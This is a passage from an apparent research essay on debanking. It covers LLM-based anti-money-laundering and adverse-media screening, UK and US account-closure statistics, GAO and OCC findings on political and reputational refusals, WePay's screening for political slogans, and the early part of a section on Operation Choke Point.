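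OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes using two models to merge lists, one as an analyst and the other as a sceptical reviewer. If their answers differ, a person decides. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) tested their system for handling money-laundering alerts. They changed one fact in a case, such as a link to a high-risk counterparty, and checked whether the decision and its explanation changed to match. The system scored 0.76 out of 1 on this test. It scored 0.62 on deciding which alerts to escalate, using a measure that combines the share of escalations that were right with the share of real cases found. All the data were synthetic, so these scores may not carry over to a bank.

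### Judging the news about a customer

Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026), in *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance*, built a system that runs adverse-media searches on its own. It retrieves ten web results for a name, and a language model gives each page three scores from 0 to 1, for whether it describes the person being screened, how negative the description is, and how high-risk the activity is. The system then combines these into a final score.

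Leading computer scientists scored between 0.015 and 0.029 on average, depending on the model. Public officeholders averaged at most 0.087, people on regulators' watchlists about 0.17, and people under US sanctions between 0.73 and 0.86. The gap between the computer scientists and the sanctioned people is large, but the test was probably easy. Prominent academics have many harmless pages under their names, while the top results for a sanctioned person may well include the sanctions notice itself. An ordinary customer who shares a name with a fraudster would be a harder case.

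None of the three questions mentions financial crime, so a campaigner with hostile press coverage and an arrest at a demonstration might score high under the default settings. An operator can change the target by rewriting the questions in a settings file, without retraining the model.

News text can also introduce bias. Hadj Kacem, Khanfir and Papadakis (2026), in *Towards a more efficient bias detection in financial language models*, changed protected attributes, such as demographic details, in about 17,000 sentences of financial news. All five financial language models they tested showed bias, at rates from 0.58% to 6.05% when one attribute changed. These rates are far below those in the mortgage test, perhaps because a question about foreign origin leads a model to guess from the name.

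### The missing test of a changed target

None of these researchers changed whom the software searched for. Smith and colleagues warn that matching tools built for compliance could also support "adversarial profiling", but they did not test this. No published experiment appears to have replaced a sanctions list with a list of activists and measured the result.

A test that changes only the screening list would be cheap to run, since Huyut has published the code, the policy and the invented customers. The researcher would keep the matching software, language model, threshold and customers the same, and compare lists of sanctioned people, invented activists and invented chess-club members. The three lists should be of equal length and have the same mix of name origins. The chess-club list would help separate a reaction to politics from a reaction to any list unrelated to sanctions. With about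 1,200 listed customers per list, as in Huyut's study, a difference of three percentage points in detection should be visible.

In a second round, the researcher would keep the lists and change the written instructions, first stating the new purpose openly ("find supporters of this movement") and then putting it in official language ("assess public-order risk"). The researcher would mainly measure the share of targets found, the number of other customers flagged, and how often the model refused. The researcher should also record how long each change took, whether it appeared in the system's logs, and whether analysts who saw only the alerts noticed anything odd.

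Fuzzy-matching software would almost certainly work the same way if an operator swapped the list for another, since it compares only letters. Language models are harder to predict. Huyut's models received each listed person's names, birth dates, nationalities and country of birth, but not the reason for the listing. If an operator swapped that list and left the policy unchanged, the model would have almost no grounds to refuse. A system that also reads news about the customer would be more likely to expose the change.

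### What happens after the alert

A laboratory test ends when the software produces a result, but in a bank somebody then has to act on it. The FCA describes a retail bank whose controls raised alerts about a newly sanctioned person, but which released payments before restricting the account. Staff at another bank marked a customer's frozen account but did not cancel the products attached to it, so a debit card payment still went through. At a wholesale bank, a data feed failed and a set of transactions never reached the screening software. Better matching would not have prevented any of these errors.

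All three errors favoured the sanctioned side, as one would expect when a regulator is looking for sanctions breaches. The tests are just as uninformative about the opposite kind of conduct, such as a manager closing an account after the software has cleared it. They used invented customers, who could not lose wages or send in papers to prove their innocence, and no researcher closed an account.

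More realistic data would only partly help. An FCA project report on synthetic money-laundering data (2026) lists balancing realism with privacy among its challenges, since data that closely resemble real customers can reveal information about them. Even data that perfectly copied a bank's customers would leave out its managers, their fear of fines and their opinions of particular customers. In all of these tests, the people who chose the list and wrote the instructions wanted the software to do its stated job.

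## What statistics show about de-risking

Banks in the UK ended their dealings with 453,230 customers for financial-crime reasons in 2024/25, according to the FCA's *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026), a reply to a freedom of information request. The figure extends a yearly series that began in 2016. Most other statistics on de-risking are older, and some come from surveys that few banks answered.

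### The rise in UK closures

About 243 retail and wholesale banks report to the FCA each year how many customer relationships they ended because of financial crime. They should count a customer only if financial crime, which includes crimes such as benefit fraud, was the main reason.

| Year | Customer relationships ended |
|---|---|
| 2016/17 | 45,091 |
| 2017/18 | 72,699 |
| 2018/19 | 189,801 |
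| 2019/20 | 229,350 |
| 2020/21 | 340,133 |
| 2021/22 | 343,350 |
| 2022/23 | 317,290 |
| 2023/24 | 408,218 |
| 2024/25 | 453,230 |

The FCA warns that the first figure may be unreliable, because it allowed firms to do their best with that return while they adapted their systems. The number has still grown more than sixfold since 2017/18. The FCA has also quoted its question to firms in two ways, one of which covers customers the bank refused, so some firms may be counting refusals too.

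Growing fear of fines could explain the rise, since a bank that expects a larger fine closes accounts at a lower level of risk. But banks may also have found more criminals. Fraudsters move stolen money through the accounts of "money mules", who pass it on for them, sometimes unwittingly. According to the FCA's *Firms' use of the National Fraud Database*, 25 firms removed 194,084 mules between January 2022 and September 2023. That is about 111,000 a year, roughly a third of the exits in the 2022/23 figure if all 25 firms report to that series. The controls are meant to remove mules, but the firms entered only 37% of these people in the National Fraud Database, through which firms warn each other about fraud. They may have neglected to report the rest, or had enough evidence to close an account but too little to report the customer to other banks.

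The FCA does not routinely count closures for other reasons. In August 2023, amid a political dispute over whether banks were dropping customers for their views, it asked 34 firms for data. The answers were too uneven to average, so the FCA's *UK Payment Accounts* (2023) gives only the range for the middle half of firms. In the year to June 2023, those firms closed between 0.2% and 3.4% of personal accounts and 1% to 6.9% of business accounts. The most common reasons by far were dormancy and concerns about financial crime.

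In this exercise, firms in the middle range had refused between 1% and 35.7% of applications for basic bank accounts, the free accounts that the nine largest providers must offer to people who can't get an ordinary one. The FCA's *UK Payment Accounts Access and Closures* (2024) attributes most of this variation to differences in record-keeping. Some firms ran their financial-crime checks before a customer reached the application for a basic account, so they didn't record the people they turned away at that stage as refusals.

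In a separate count for small businesses, eight major banks told a committee of MPs that they had closed just under 142,000 accounts in one year, according to City A.M.'s *Business ‘debanking’ complaints nearly double in a year*. The banks' common reasons included financial crime and "risk appetite", which can cover a customer who has done nothing wrong but isn't worth the risk. Some of the MPs suspected that the main reasons were cost and reputation.

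Many charity representatives told the FCA that they struggled to open and keep accounts, but there is no count of the charities affected. They found banks' requests for information hard to meet, and application forms had no obvious place for roles such as treasurer. Many firms did not record customers' sectors, so they could not say how many customers they had turned away in each one. Firms had good records of British expatriates, who have foreign addresses, and of people in prominent public positions, whom the rules require them to identify. A bank has no similar reason to record that a customer is Muslim, so data of this kind can't show whether Muslims lose their accounts more often than other people.

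### Money-transfer firms

The closure rule predicts that banks will first drop customers who earn them little and could bring a large fine. Money-transfer firms, which carry most of the money that migrants send home, fit that description. In 2015 the World Bank surveyed governments, banks and money-transfer firms in the G20 countries and published the results in its *Report on the G20 Survey on De-risking Activities in the Remittance Market*.

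The share of transfer firms that lost at least one bank account during the year rose from 28% in 2010 to 54% in 2014. By the time of the survey, 23 of the 82 firms that answered could no longer get banking services for their transfers. Seventeen of the 23 kept going by using other transfer firms, moving cash physically or running the business through personal bank accounts, so some of the closures probably made the money harder to monitor.

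Banks and money-transfer firms broadly agreed that accounts were closed because of low profits, fear of regulators, pressure from other banks, doubts about the firms' controls and reputation risk. Neither group put actual breaches of money-laundering rules by the firms among its top five reasons. Seventy-eight percent of the firms had no record of any sanction, and only two of the 13 governments that answered knew of a bank punished over a money-transfer client.

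This is good evidence of over-application, because the banks' fear seems out of proportion to the firms' record. A bank could reply that a clean record proves little if nobody inspects the firms. Only 13 of the 25 banks thought supervision of the sector was sufficient, compared with 11 of the 13 governments.

The sample is a bigger problem. The World Bank invited 3,000 banks to take part and 25 (0.8%) answered, as did about 16% of the money-transfer firms. Firms that had lost accounts had more reason to answer, which would inflate the figures, but firms that had closed because they had no bank could not answer, which would lower them. The World Bank notes that the respondents included some of the largest companies in the market. The survey is a fair guide to the direction of change up to 2014 but doesn't measure its size well.

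### Correspondent banking

Nadia Petrova's bank probably has no branch in the country where the workshop is, so it pays the workshop through a correspondent, a bank that holds deposits for other banks and makes payments on their behalf. Her bank sends the correspondent an instruction over SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks. The correspondent takes the money from her bank's deposit and passes it to the workshop's bank or to another correspondent closer to it.

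If the workshop's bank has lost its correspondents, no chain of banks connects it to Petrova's bank, however careful Petrova's bank may be. In a small country, three or four local banks may all depend on the same American bank for dollars. If that bank ends the relationships, importers can pay for goods in dollars and families can receive money from relatives abroad only through more expensive routes. One decision therefore affects every customer of those local banks. The American bank never meets these customers and has to rely on the local banks' checks, but it is the one that US authorities can fine.

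Many banks in emerging markets rely on one main correspondent bank for dollars, according to *Engineering resilience* (2026), from the trade publication *Trade Treasury Payments*.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, uses SWIFT messages to track the decline in correspondent banking. *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* explains that a message from one country to another marks a corridor, and that researchers count the banks that sent or received messages in each corridor. BIS's *New correspondent banking data* (2020) reported that the number of active correspondents fell by about 22% between 2011 and 2019, including about 3% in 2019. By 2022 the total fall was roughly a quarter, which implies a decline of only about 1% a year after 2019. A BIS speech in November 2025 described the decline as global and still compared regions over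 2011 to 2022. Trade Treasury Payments reports that the decline slowed further through 2024 and 2025.

The SWIFT data cannot show how much of the fall in correspondents is de-risking, because they contain only messages, not the reasons relationships ended. The volume and value of cross-border payments grew while the number of correspondents fell, so the remaining ones carry more traffic, but ordinary consolidation would produce the same pattern. If two correspondents merge, the count falls even if every local bank keeps its service. The count also includes a bank once for each corridor it serves, so a large bank that leaves ten tiny corridors lowers the total by ten. The World Bank therefore separates business reasons for lost relationships from regulatory and risk reasons.

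### Compliance or cost on the Mexican border

*Bank Secrecy Act* (2018), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, came closer to separating the two kinds of reason. GAO surveyed 406 banks about the years 2014 to 2016, including all 115 that operated near the Mexican border. The response rate was 46.5%. GAO estimated that 80% of the border banks had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk, and that 80% had refused or limited accounts for some types of business because those customers drew closer attention from regulators. Both estimates have a margin of error of plus or minus 11 percentage points.

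Banks admitted that they had turned away categories of customer because of how regulators would react. One told GAO that money-services businesses brought very high risk for very little reward. By 2015, Nathan Sheets, a US Treasury official, had also heard from banks that they closed accounts more because managing the risk had become too expensive than because they could not manage it.

The 80% is a share of banks, though, so a bank that closed one account in three years counts as much as a bank that closed thousands. In the survey, fifteen banks reported closing 5,396 personal accounts at border branches in 2016, and one very large bank closed 4,402 of them. The largest banks closed less than half a percent of their accounts. So a change of policy at one bank can account for most of a region's closures, and a survey that this bank didn't answer would miss them.

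GAO's interviews also show how a defensive report can lead a bank to close an innocent customer's account. An estimated 93% of border banks had closed accounts because of suspicious activity reports. Three of the 19 banks interviewed automatically closed an account after a set number of reports, between one and four. Some banks told GAO they had filed reports to avoid criticism from examiners, not because they found the activity suspicious. GAO does not say that any one bank did both, but a bank that did would be closing accounts because of reports on activity it did not find suspicious.

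A bank closed the account of a produce trader on the border because of the sums arriving from her affiliated business in Mexico, and she needed almost seven months to open a new one. A second bank stopped serving wholesalers of used clothing because it could not tell where their Mexican customers' cash came from. Those customers cross the border and pay cash for whole pallets.

To compare how compliance and commercial factors affect branch closures, GAO built a statistical model that predicts whether each US county will lose a bank branch in the next year. The model includes commercial factors, such as income and age, because people in richer and younger places are more likely to bank by phone. It also includes the number of suspicious activity reports that local branches file and whether the government has named the county a drug-trafficking area.

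GAO found that branch closures were linked to both money-laundering risk and how urban a county was. A county with 200 suspicious activity reports per billion dollars of deposits was about 8 percentage points more likely to lose a branch than a county with none, and a county in a drug-trafficking area was about 11 points more likely than other counties. The most urban counties were 22 points more likely to lose a branch than the most rural. Since border counties are about as urban as the rest of the country but banks there file far more reports, GAO concluded that money-laundering risk probably mattered relatively more there.

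GAO accepts that the model can't prove that the rules caused the closures. A county with many reports may have cautious banks, many criminals or both. The model also covers closures of branches, not accounts. Six of the ten banks that discussed a branch closure with GAO said compliance had played no part in it, and the other four said the cost of compliance could be a factor.

Comparing closures over time would give stronger evidence. Representatives of one border bank told GAO that many banks in the region had stopped serving cross-border businesses because of the 2012 action against HSBC, whose weak controls, according to the authorities, had exposed it to illicit cash from across the border. If so, closures should have jumped after 2012 at banks with many such customers and stayed flat at similar banks with few. Commercial trends would affect both groups, so the difference between their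 changes in closures would be a fair estimate of the action's effect. The Italian study of inspected and uninspected banks used this design for suspicious activity reports. GAO's survey can't be used this way because its questions only cover the period from 2014, after the action.

### Complaints about politics and religion

The US has no yearly count like the FCA's, so the argument over political debanking has relied on complaints. In August 2025 President Trump ordered banks not to discriminate against customers on political or religious grounds. Reuters then searched the detailed complaints about closed accounts that Americans had sent to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) since 2012. Only 35 of 8,361, about one in 240, contained any of the words "politics", "religion", "conservative" or "Christian", according to Insurance Journal's *Just 35 Complaints of Debanking Cite Political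 Bias Despite Trump Order* (2025).

Reuters's search was crude. If it matched only the exact terms, it would miss "political" and "religious", and it would certainly miss "Muslim", "mosque" and "gun". It would also count complaints that used "conservative" in a non-political sense, as in "a conservative estimate". But so few complaints matched that a better search would probably not change the finding much. If Reuters missed nine relevant complaints for each one it found, the total would be 350, or about 4% of the complaints searched.

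A more serious problem is that many customers can only guess why they lost their accounts, because suspicious activity reports are secret. A manager might close a campaigner's account out of dislike, and the campaigner might complain only about the missing explanation. Another campaigner might blame politics when the bank had found fraud.

Complaint counts understate closures because few people complain. In GAO's survey, a few dozen banks reported closing 54,695 accounts over money-laundering risk in 2016, more than six times the number of detailed complaints that Reuters found in 13 years. Which?'s *What is de-banking and could it happen to you?* reports that the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service received 3,858 complaints about closures in 2023/24, up from 2,683 a year earlier. UK banks ended 408,218 relationships for financial-crime reasons in the same year, so fewer than one closure in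 a hundred reached the ombudsman.

Complaints can also overstate wrongdoing. The CFPB does not check whether a complaint is true before passing it to the bank, as the law firm Morgan Lewis (2015) objected. A money mule whose account the bank rightly closed can still file a complaint. CFPB (2026) removes duplicates and submissions it cannot act on from its annual totals, but this does not verify the remaining claims. News coverage can also prompt people to file.

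Complaints are a better guide to how banks treat customers whose accounts they close. American Banker's *How big of a problem is debanking?* reports an analysis of closure complaints from March 2022 to October 2024, which found that many customers had no notice and often waited 30 to 60 days for their money. The Senate Banking Committee found hundreds of complaints about missing explanations. It also counted 451 complaints of improper closure against Chime, a financial technology company, about as many as against very large regional banks. Automated fraud controls could be one cause. Lax checks when customers sign up could be another, since the FCA has told payment firms that better checks at that stage reduce later suspensions.

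The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, uses the Reuters count to argue that political debanking is rare. Its *Understanding Debanking* distinguishes closures under government pressure from other kinds and warns that people easily confuse them. According to American Banker's *Cato report says administration misdiagnosed debanking*, Cato attributes well-known cases, including those of Muslim customers and Christian nonprofits, to risks such as legal exposure, opaque international payments and geography. Cato may be right about the banks' motives, but avoiding certain countries can have much the same effect as religious bias. A bank that avoids payments to Syria or Somalia will turn away many Muslim charities without considering religion, and the charities' complaints may not mention religion either.

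UK firms also reported very few cases. The 34 firms that answered the FCA in 2023 listed four closures and four complaints under "expression of political or any other opinions". The FCA asked about them and found that opinion was not the main reason in any of them. Most involved behaviour such as racist language to staff. The count depends on what employees recorded, and many firms had filed large numbers of closures under "other".

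### Where a change of target would be hidden

Nobody checks afterwards whether the 453,230 people were criminals. If a tenth of them were innocent, banks would be wrongly removing about 45,000 people a year, but the FCA's return would look the same whether the share were 1% or 50%. The evidence of over-application therefore comes from the surveys, in which banks said they had shut out whole categories of business for fear of regulators or for lack of profit. The surveys show that this happened, mainly before 2017, but give little indication of how many people it affects now.

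Repurposing would be much harder to see in these figures. Suppose a bank added 500 lawful campaigners to its internal watchlist and closed all their accounts, recording the reason as financial crime. They would make up 0.11% of the UK total for 2024/25, which grew by 45,012 that year, about 90 times as many. A redirected system could also monitor people without closing any accounts, which would not affect these figures at all.

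The figures don't show how many closures software caused. The FCA asks banks how many relationships they ended, but not whether an alert started the process. GAO asked for reasons such as suspicious activity reports or missing documents. A bank can stop serving money-transfer firms without software, and a clerk could apply an automatic rule about the number of reports. In 2023 the FCA was still working to understand how firms used AI in decisions about accounts. The FCA could add two questions to its yearly return: how many closures began with an automated alert, broken down by the list or model that raised it, and how many of those customers later got their accounts back. Banks could answer both with totals, without revealing that they had reported any particular customer.

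## What regulators found in banks' own files

Bank regulators can demand the emails, review notes and policy manuals that record why a bank dropped customers, which yearly totals don't show. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, demanded them from the nine largest in 2025 and 2026. It found employees who had discussed customers' politics when deciding whether to serve them, and one screening system that flagged political slogans.

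### How the OCC ran its review

The review carried out President Trump's executive order of August 2025, which told regulators to look for political and religious debanking. It covered BMO, Bank of America, Capital One, Citibank, JPMorgan Chase, PNC, TD, U.S. Bank and Wells Fargo. The OCC (2025) published preliminary findings in December on policies in force from 2020 to 2023. The final report, published on 14 October 2026, extended the period to September 2025.

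OCC staff reviewed nearly 100,000 complaints from the agency's own database, other government bodies and third parties. According to *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026), the banks also sent about 50,000 documents, some 420,000 pages, on their policies and on decisions about individual customers. The documents are more valuable than the complaints, which were all Reuters had to search, because examiners can see in them what employees wrote to each other at the time.

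### Policies on unpopular industries

The preliminary findings are mostly about whole industries. The OCC found that banks had restricted customers in nine categories: Arctic oil and gas, coal, firearms, private prisons, payday lenders and debt collectors, tobacco, adult entertainment, political committees and parties, and digital assets such as cryptocurrency. All nine banks had such policies, though not every bank restricted every industry.

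The OCC objected mainly to the banks' reasons for restricting certain industries. One bank restricted industries whose activities were legal but "contrary to" its values. Employees at another attributed the limits on coal to "a high level of protest, headline and mission-related reputation risk". At least two banks cited polarised public opinion about guns. For digital assets, however, banks often gave financial crime as the reason.

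The OCC calls a wide range of restrictions debanking, which makes it easier to say that all nine banks did it. Many of the coal, Arctic and firearms policies limited lending, and some policies only required a senior employee's approval. A mining company that can't borrow for a new mine may still have an account to pay its workers from.

Many of the policies were also public. The banks had described several of the environmental ones in their annual reports. When the OCC (2025) announced its preliminary findings, the Comptroller, Jonathan Gould, accepted that many were "undertaken in plain sight". Some were older than the period under review. According to Banking Dive, a trade news site, Citi and Bank of America became more cautious about financing gun makers after the Parkland school shooting of 2018, during Trump's first term. Bank of America loosened its policies on firearms and energy in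 2023, while Joe Biden was president. Pressure from Biden's regulators therefore can't be the whole explanation.

### Customers with bad press

Some banks also had policies that could apply to any customer. One warned that clients "previously or currently subject to negative media and/or controversy" might need a heightened review. Another told staff to escalate relationships that could cause negative news coverage. Parts of a third bank required a heightened review of customers that had experienced strikes, demonstrations, blockades or security threats.

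None of these rules depends on whether the customer did anything wrong. A clinic that protesters blockade or a mosque that receives bomb threats would qualify. The word "previously" means that a newspaper's false accusation could count against a customer years after the paper withdrew it.

A heightened review can lead to a refusal even when the reviewer would have found nothing wrong, because reviewing a small customer can cost more than the bank earns from her. Gould described this effect at a press conference in Kentucky, saying that banks had created "procedural frictions that achieved the same result as a practical matter" (*OCC Comptroller Gould*, 2026).

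A bank could easily apply such a policy with adverse-media software. The system that Chernakov and colleagues built does not distinguish bad press about crimes from other bad press, so a bank could use its scores without changing anything. But an employee reading the news could apply the policy too. Alison Council, in a public comment on a proposed US rule about reputation risk, blamed inaccurate AI algorithms for driving banks' calculations of that risk. The preliminary findings do not mention software, so they neither support nor contradict this claim.

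### What employees wrote about customers

The final report added individual cases, several of which Brown (2026) describes in *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics*. In 2021 PNC refused a line of credit to a media company after employees raised concerns about its conservative owners. One employee wrote that the owners' public views were "very contrary to PNC's beliefs/values". Politics was therefore part of the discussion, though the bank may also have had other reasons.

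Capital One declined to serve groups on both sides of politics: a gun rights organisation, organisations that supported abortion rights, and a public education group whose political arm had endorsed Democrats. An employee noted that the political contributions of one of the abortion rights organisations "are about 95% Democrat", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by The Patriot Post.

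JPMorgan refused commercial services to a conservative retailer several times between 2021 and 2023. The Jerusalem Post's *US banks investigated over accusations of political, religious discrimination* reports that a senior employee then had the phrases "right-wing" and "very tasteless, gun-centric videos" removed from the retailer's records. This is probably the most worrying detail in the review, because anyone who read the edited file, including an auditor, would have found a refusal with no sign of politics in it. A model trained on such files would learn to refuse similar retailers, and the people checking its training data would not see why.

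Devine (2026) reports in *Major banks closed accounts of MAGA, pro-life and other conservative groups*, a New York Post article, that Wells Fargo declined to lend to two firearms businesses. According to a review of one prospective client, under Biden "banks could face greater supervisory pressure to move away from lending" to the industry. The bank was counting a possible change in its regulator's attitude against the customer, much as the closure rule would predict. Devine also reports that Wells Fargo pressed a payment processor to drop a religious nonprofit because of the nonprofit's views on same-sex marriage.

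Bank of America's case comes closest to a natural experiment. After Trump returned to office, the bank tried to revive its relationship with a private prison company that it had considered too risky for its reputation, although the risks it had recorded had barely changed. The most likely explanation is that the bank's idea of reputation risk depended partly on who was in power.

The evidence in some other cases is weak. Employees at TD raised concerns about the views of an anti-immigration nonprofit that had applied for a federal pandemic loan, but the group withdrew because it did not qualify for the programme, so its politics did not affect the outcome. Brown notes that not every case in the report showed that discrimination caused a refusal.

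### Whether reputation is a good reason to refuse a customer

The OCC considers reputation too vague a standard. It found that the banks mostly had no measurable standards or objective criteria for judging reputation. A rule of April 2026, set out in eCFR's *Enforcement and Supervision Standards* (2026), now bars the OCC from criticising a bank on grounds of reputation risk. The OCC (2026) argues that supervisors have little ability to predict which customers will damage a bank's standing, but can measure whether borrowers are repaying their loans.

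Others think reputation is central to banking. Aaron Klein of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, calls banking "a reputation-based business" in American Banker's *Reputational risk rule shows why subjectivity is so hard to ban*, and considers the attacks on reputation risk misguided. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, points to the bank failures of 2023. An official review found that one of the failed banks, Signature Bank, had become more vulnerable to liquidity, reputation and regulatory risks by expanding rapidly into digital assets. Its clients included FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt.

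Signature shows why a bank's reputation can matter, because a bank whose depositors lose confidence in it can collapse within days. But its case involved a heavy concentration in one volatile industry, so it is little help in judging whether a bank needs to worry about a shop that sells political T-shirts.

Some simple arithmetic helps to separate the two. Let q be the chance that serving a customer causes a scandal, and R the profit that the bank would then lose. If V is what the customer is worth, as before, the bank gains by refusing her on grounds of reputation only when

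q × R > V.

If V is $200 and q is one in 10,000, R has to be more than $2 million. A T-shirt seller is unlikely to cost a large bank that much. A cryptocurrency exchange that holds a large share of a bank's deposits easily could, because its q and R are far higher. The employees the OCC quotes recorded that a customer was controversial and treated that as enough, without estimating q or R.

The formula also leaves out the scandal that refusing a customer can cause. Before 2025, a bank might have expected more trouble from serving a gun maker than from refusing one. Now a refusal can bring a federal investigation, so a bank that cares only about its reputation has reason to do the opposite of what it did in 2021. This seems to me a strong practical argument against the standard, which makes a customer's access to a bank depend on which side can cause the bank more trouble.

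### How common the practice is

The OCC acknowledged that it could not comprehensively measure debanking or what it had cost customers. It had looked for examples in the documents, and examples can prove that something happened without showing how often. A random sample would have given a rate. If examiners had read 1,000 refusals picked at random and found no political remark in any of them, they could have said with 95% confidence that such remarks occurred in fewer than about 0.3% of refusals, because

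(1 − 0.003)^1000 ≈ 0.05.

If they had found ten, the true rate would probably have been between 0.5% and 1.8%. Even that would be a minimum, because careful employees write nothing down and others edit the file afterwards. Banks may also keep poor records of the people they refuse, as the FCA found in the UK.

The FCA's 2023 review did not find any account closed mainly because of the customer's opinions. This is nearly the opposite of the OCC's conclusion, but part of the difference comes from their methods. The FCA asked firms to sort closures by recorded reason, then looked more closely at the few that firms had labelled as opinion, so its method misses any that staff mislabel. JPMorgan's edited file would probably have been filed under another heading. PNC's refusal of a credit line would not have appeared in a count of closed payment accounts. The OCC's method finds striking cases but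 doesn't show whether they are rare.

Compliance makes the counting harder still, because money-laundering rules can justify a refusal. The OCC accepted this but warned that a bank could use the rules as a "pretext" for turning away a customer it disliked. Banks often cited financial crime when they restricted the digital-asset industry, and the concern may have been sincere, since a bank that misses a launderer can face a large fine. An examiner who suspects a pretext can check whether the bank kept other customers with the same risk score, or whether it recorded the compliance concern only after somebody had objected to the customer's politics. OCC examiners can also read any suspicious activity reports on the customer.

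### How political the report is

There are good reasons to be wary of the OCC's account. Before the review began, the executive order had already assumed that political debanking was a problem. Trump sued JPMorgan in January 2026, alleging that it had closed his accounts for political reasons, which the bank denies. Gould presented the findings alongside a Republican congressman, Andy Barr, less than three weeks before the midterm elections. He called the report "irrefutable evidence" of discrimination, although its finding about all nine banks was only that their policies may have led to refusals.

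The complaints could also be lopsided. In September 2025 the OCC added instructions to its consumer website for reporting debanking, a month after the president drew public attention to the subject. Conservatives were probably more likely to respond, so more complaints from conservatives would not prove that banks treated them worse.

The OCC's report includes Capital One's refusals of liberal groups, which a purely partisan report would have left out. Its strongest evidence is what bank employees wrote, and the OCC's motives for looking do not change that. The report weakens an earlier claim by Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve, who insisted that there was no evidence of politically motivated debanking, according to American Banker's *OCC drops reputational risk from exams amid debanking debate*. There is now some evidence, though not of a widespread practice.

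JPMorgan replied that its policies prohibit political and religious discrimination and that it had improved its practices. It also agreed with the administration that years of regulatory scrutiny had made banks too cautious. Most of the other banks let the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, reply for them. It said it supported efforts to prevent discrimination and wanted supervisors to concentrate on "material financial risk". Both replies partly blame regulators, which serves the banks' interests, but the Wells Fargo file suggests the criticism has some merit. Mondaq's *OCC Releases Preliminary Findings from Debanking Investigation* describes banks as having to obey current requirements while risking later punishment from the same regulators for doing so.

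The review is not a court ruling, and it is unclear how much punishment will follow. The order requires the OCC to refer religion-based violations of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to the Attorney General, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *OCC Issues Preliminary Findings on Its Supervisory Review of Large Banks* (2025). The Act does not protect political opinion, so PNC's refusal of the media company may not have violated it.

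### A search for political words

In most of these cases people made the judgements, and software may have played no part. But at WePay, a payment company that JPMorgan owned, a screening system regularly flagged the terms "MAGA", "Make America Great" and "America First" in merchants' profiles, websites and transaction information, according to Devine. WBAP's *Federal Review Finds JPMorgan Unit Screened For ‘MAGA,’ Religious Terms* (2026) reports that WePay also screened for religious terms, and that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has opened an investigation into possible debanking violations.

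WePay closed the account of a merchant who sold Trump merchandise, on the grounds that it promoted "hate, violence, or racial intolerance". In September 2021 it closed another after flagging a shirt that called Biden illegitimate and a flag that celebrated a Trump election victory. It also closed the account of a nonprofit over its positions on LGBTQ issues. It stopped processing payments for an event because of the organiser's social media posts, then reversed the decision.

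WePay's reason for the first closure suggests how the terms got onto the list. A payment company that bans hateful goods needs a way to find them, and a list of words is the simplest. Somebody could have started with racial slurs and the names of extremist groups, then added slogans that had appeared next to them. That sequence fits Koops's definition of function creep, because each new word looks like a better way of doing the same job. By the end, the system was finding supporters of a sitting or former president. This sequence is a guess, and a manager could equally have added the slogans all at once.

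The slogans were also poor search terms. A plain search for "America First" matches America First Credit Union, a large lender in Utah, and a search for "MAGA" matches shops that sell anti-Trump badges. The outcome then depends on the person who reviews the alert, and at WePay some reviewers apparently shared the assumption behind the list.

WePay is the review's clearest case of software aimed at political expression, but it is weaker evidence that a bank repurposed its financial-crime screening. WePay seems to have been enforcing a rule about offensive goods, and the flagged merchants were not on any sanctions list. The distinction may not matter much in practice, because the system read customer profiles and payment data, which fraud and sanctions screening also use. It did not need artificial intelligence to search that data for a slogan.

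JPMorgan's spokesperson said that WePay "did not meet our expectations", that the bank had "identified it, corrected it", and that the business no longer operates. The Jerusalem Post reported that the revelations had led to the closure, but the spokesperson is not quoted as saying so. If JPMorgan did find the problem itself, it matters how long that took, because a system that flags the wrong merchants produces the same kind of alerts as one that works properly. A dated log of changes to the list of terms would show who added each slogan, when they added it and when it was removed.

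## United States: government requests that gave bank screening new targets

WePay seems to have compiled its list of political slogans on its own. But in four episodes since 2013, US officials asked or pressed banks to look for something new and left them to decide how far to go.

The government usually makes these requests through FinCEN, which sends banks advisories that describe a type of crime and list warning signs, called red flags. Many advisories also give a key term for banks to include in any suspicious activity report about that crime. According to FinCEN's *Alerts/Advisories/Notices/Bulletins/Fact Sheets*, banks may use this material to improve their monitoring systems. One notice can therefore lead thousands of banks to rewrite their rules without any new law. If a bank trains a model on its past reports, the notice also affects what the model learns.

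Screening targets can change with the government. In February and July 2024, FinCEN issued alerts asking banks to report payments connected with violence by Israeli settlers against Palestinians in the West Bank. It withdrew both on 29 January 2025, nine days after President Trump returned to office, according to its list of key terms (FinCEN, 2026). Any monitoring rule a bank had written for those alerts would stay in place until someone deleted it.

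### Operation Choke Point

From 2013 to 2017, the US Justice Department ran Operation Choke Point, an investigation of banks and payment processors that collected money for merchants it suspected of fraud. Officials reasoned that fraudsters would have to stop if they couldn't collect payments. They also argued that some banks were earning fees from merchants whose customers had never agreed to pay. Many of the merchants were payday lenders, which make small, expensive, short-term loans and operate legally in many states.

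Critics objected that the government's pressure on banks affected whole trades. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, had published a list of merchant types it associated with high-risk payments. The list put payday loans and gun sales alongside Ponzi schemes, and the FDIC withdrew it in 2014. It would have been better to screen merchants by the share of their payments that customers dispute, because that measures what each merchant does.

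An investigation costs a bank legal fees even if the customer is honest, so a bank may drop a small lender it believes is innocent. A bank could do this by policy, and there is no sign that it needed software. The FDIC's list is good evidence of how officials saw these trades, but it can't prove why a particular bank dropped a particular lender, since payday lenders were also commercially risky customers.

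The 2026 rule on reputation risk also stops examiners from citing that risk to press a bank into closing an account, as the law firm Spencer Fane explains in *The Debanking Minefield* (2026). Examiners can still cite financial crime, which was the ground in all the later episodes.

### Search terms after 6 January 2021

On 6 January 2021, a crowd of Trump's supporters broke into the US Capitol. Investigators wanted to identify the attackers and feared more violence at the inauguration two weeks later. FinCEN circulated material to help banks find customers who might be involved.

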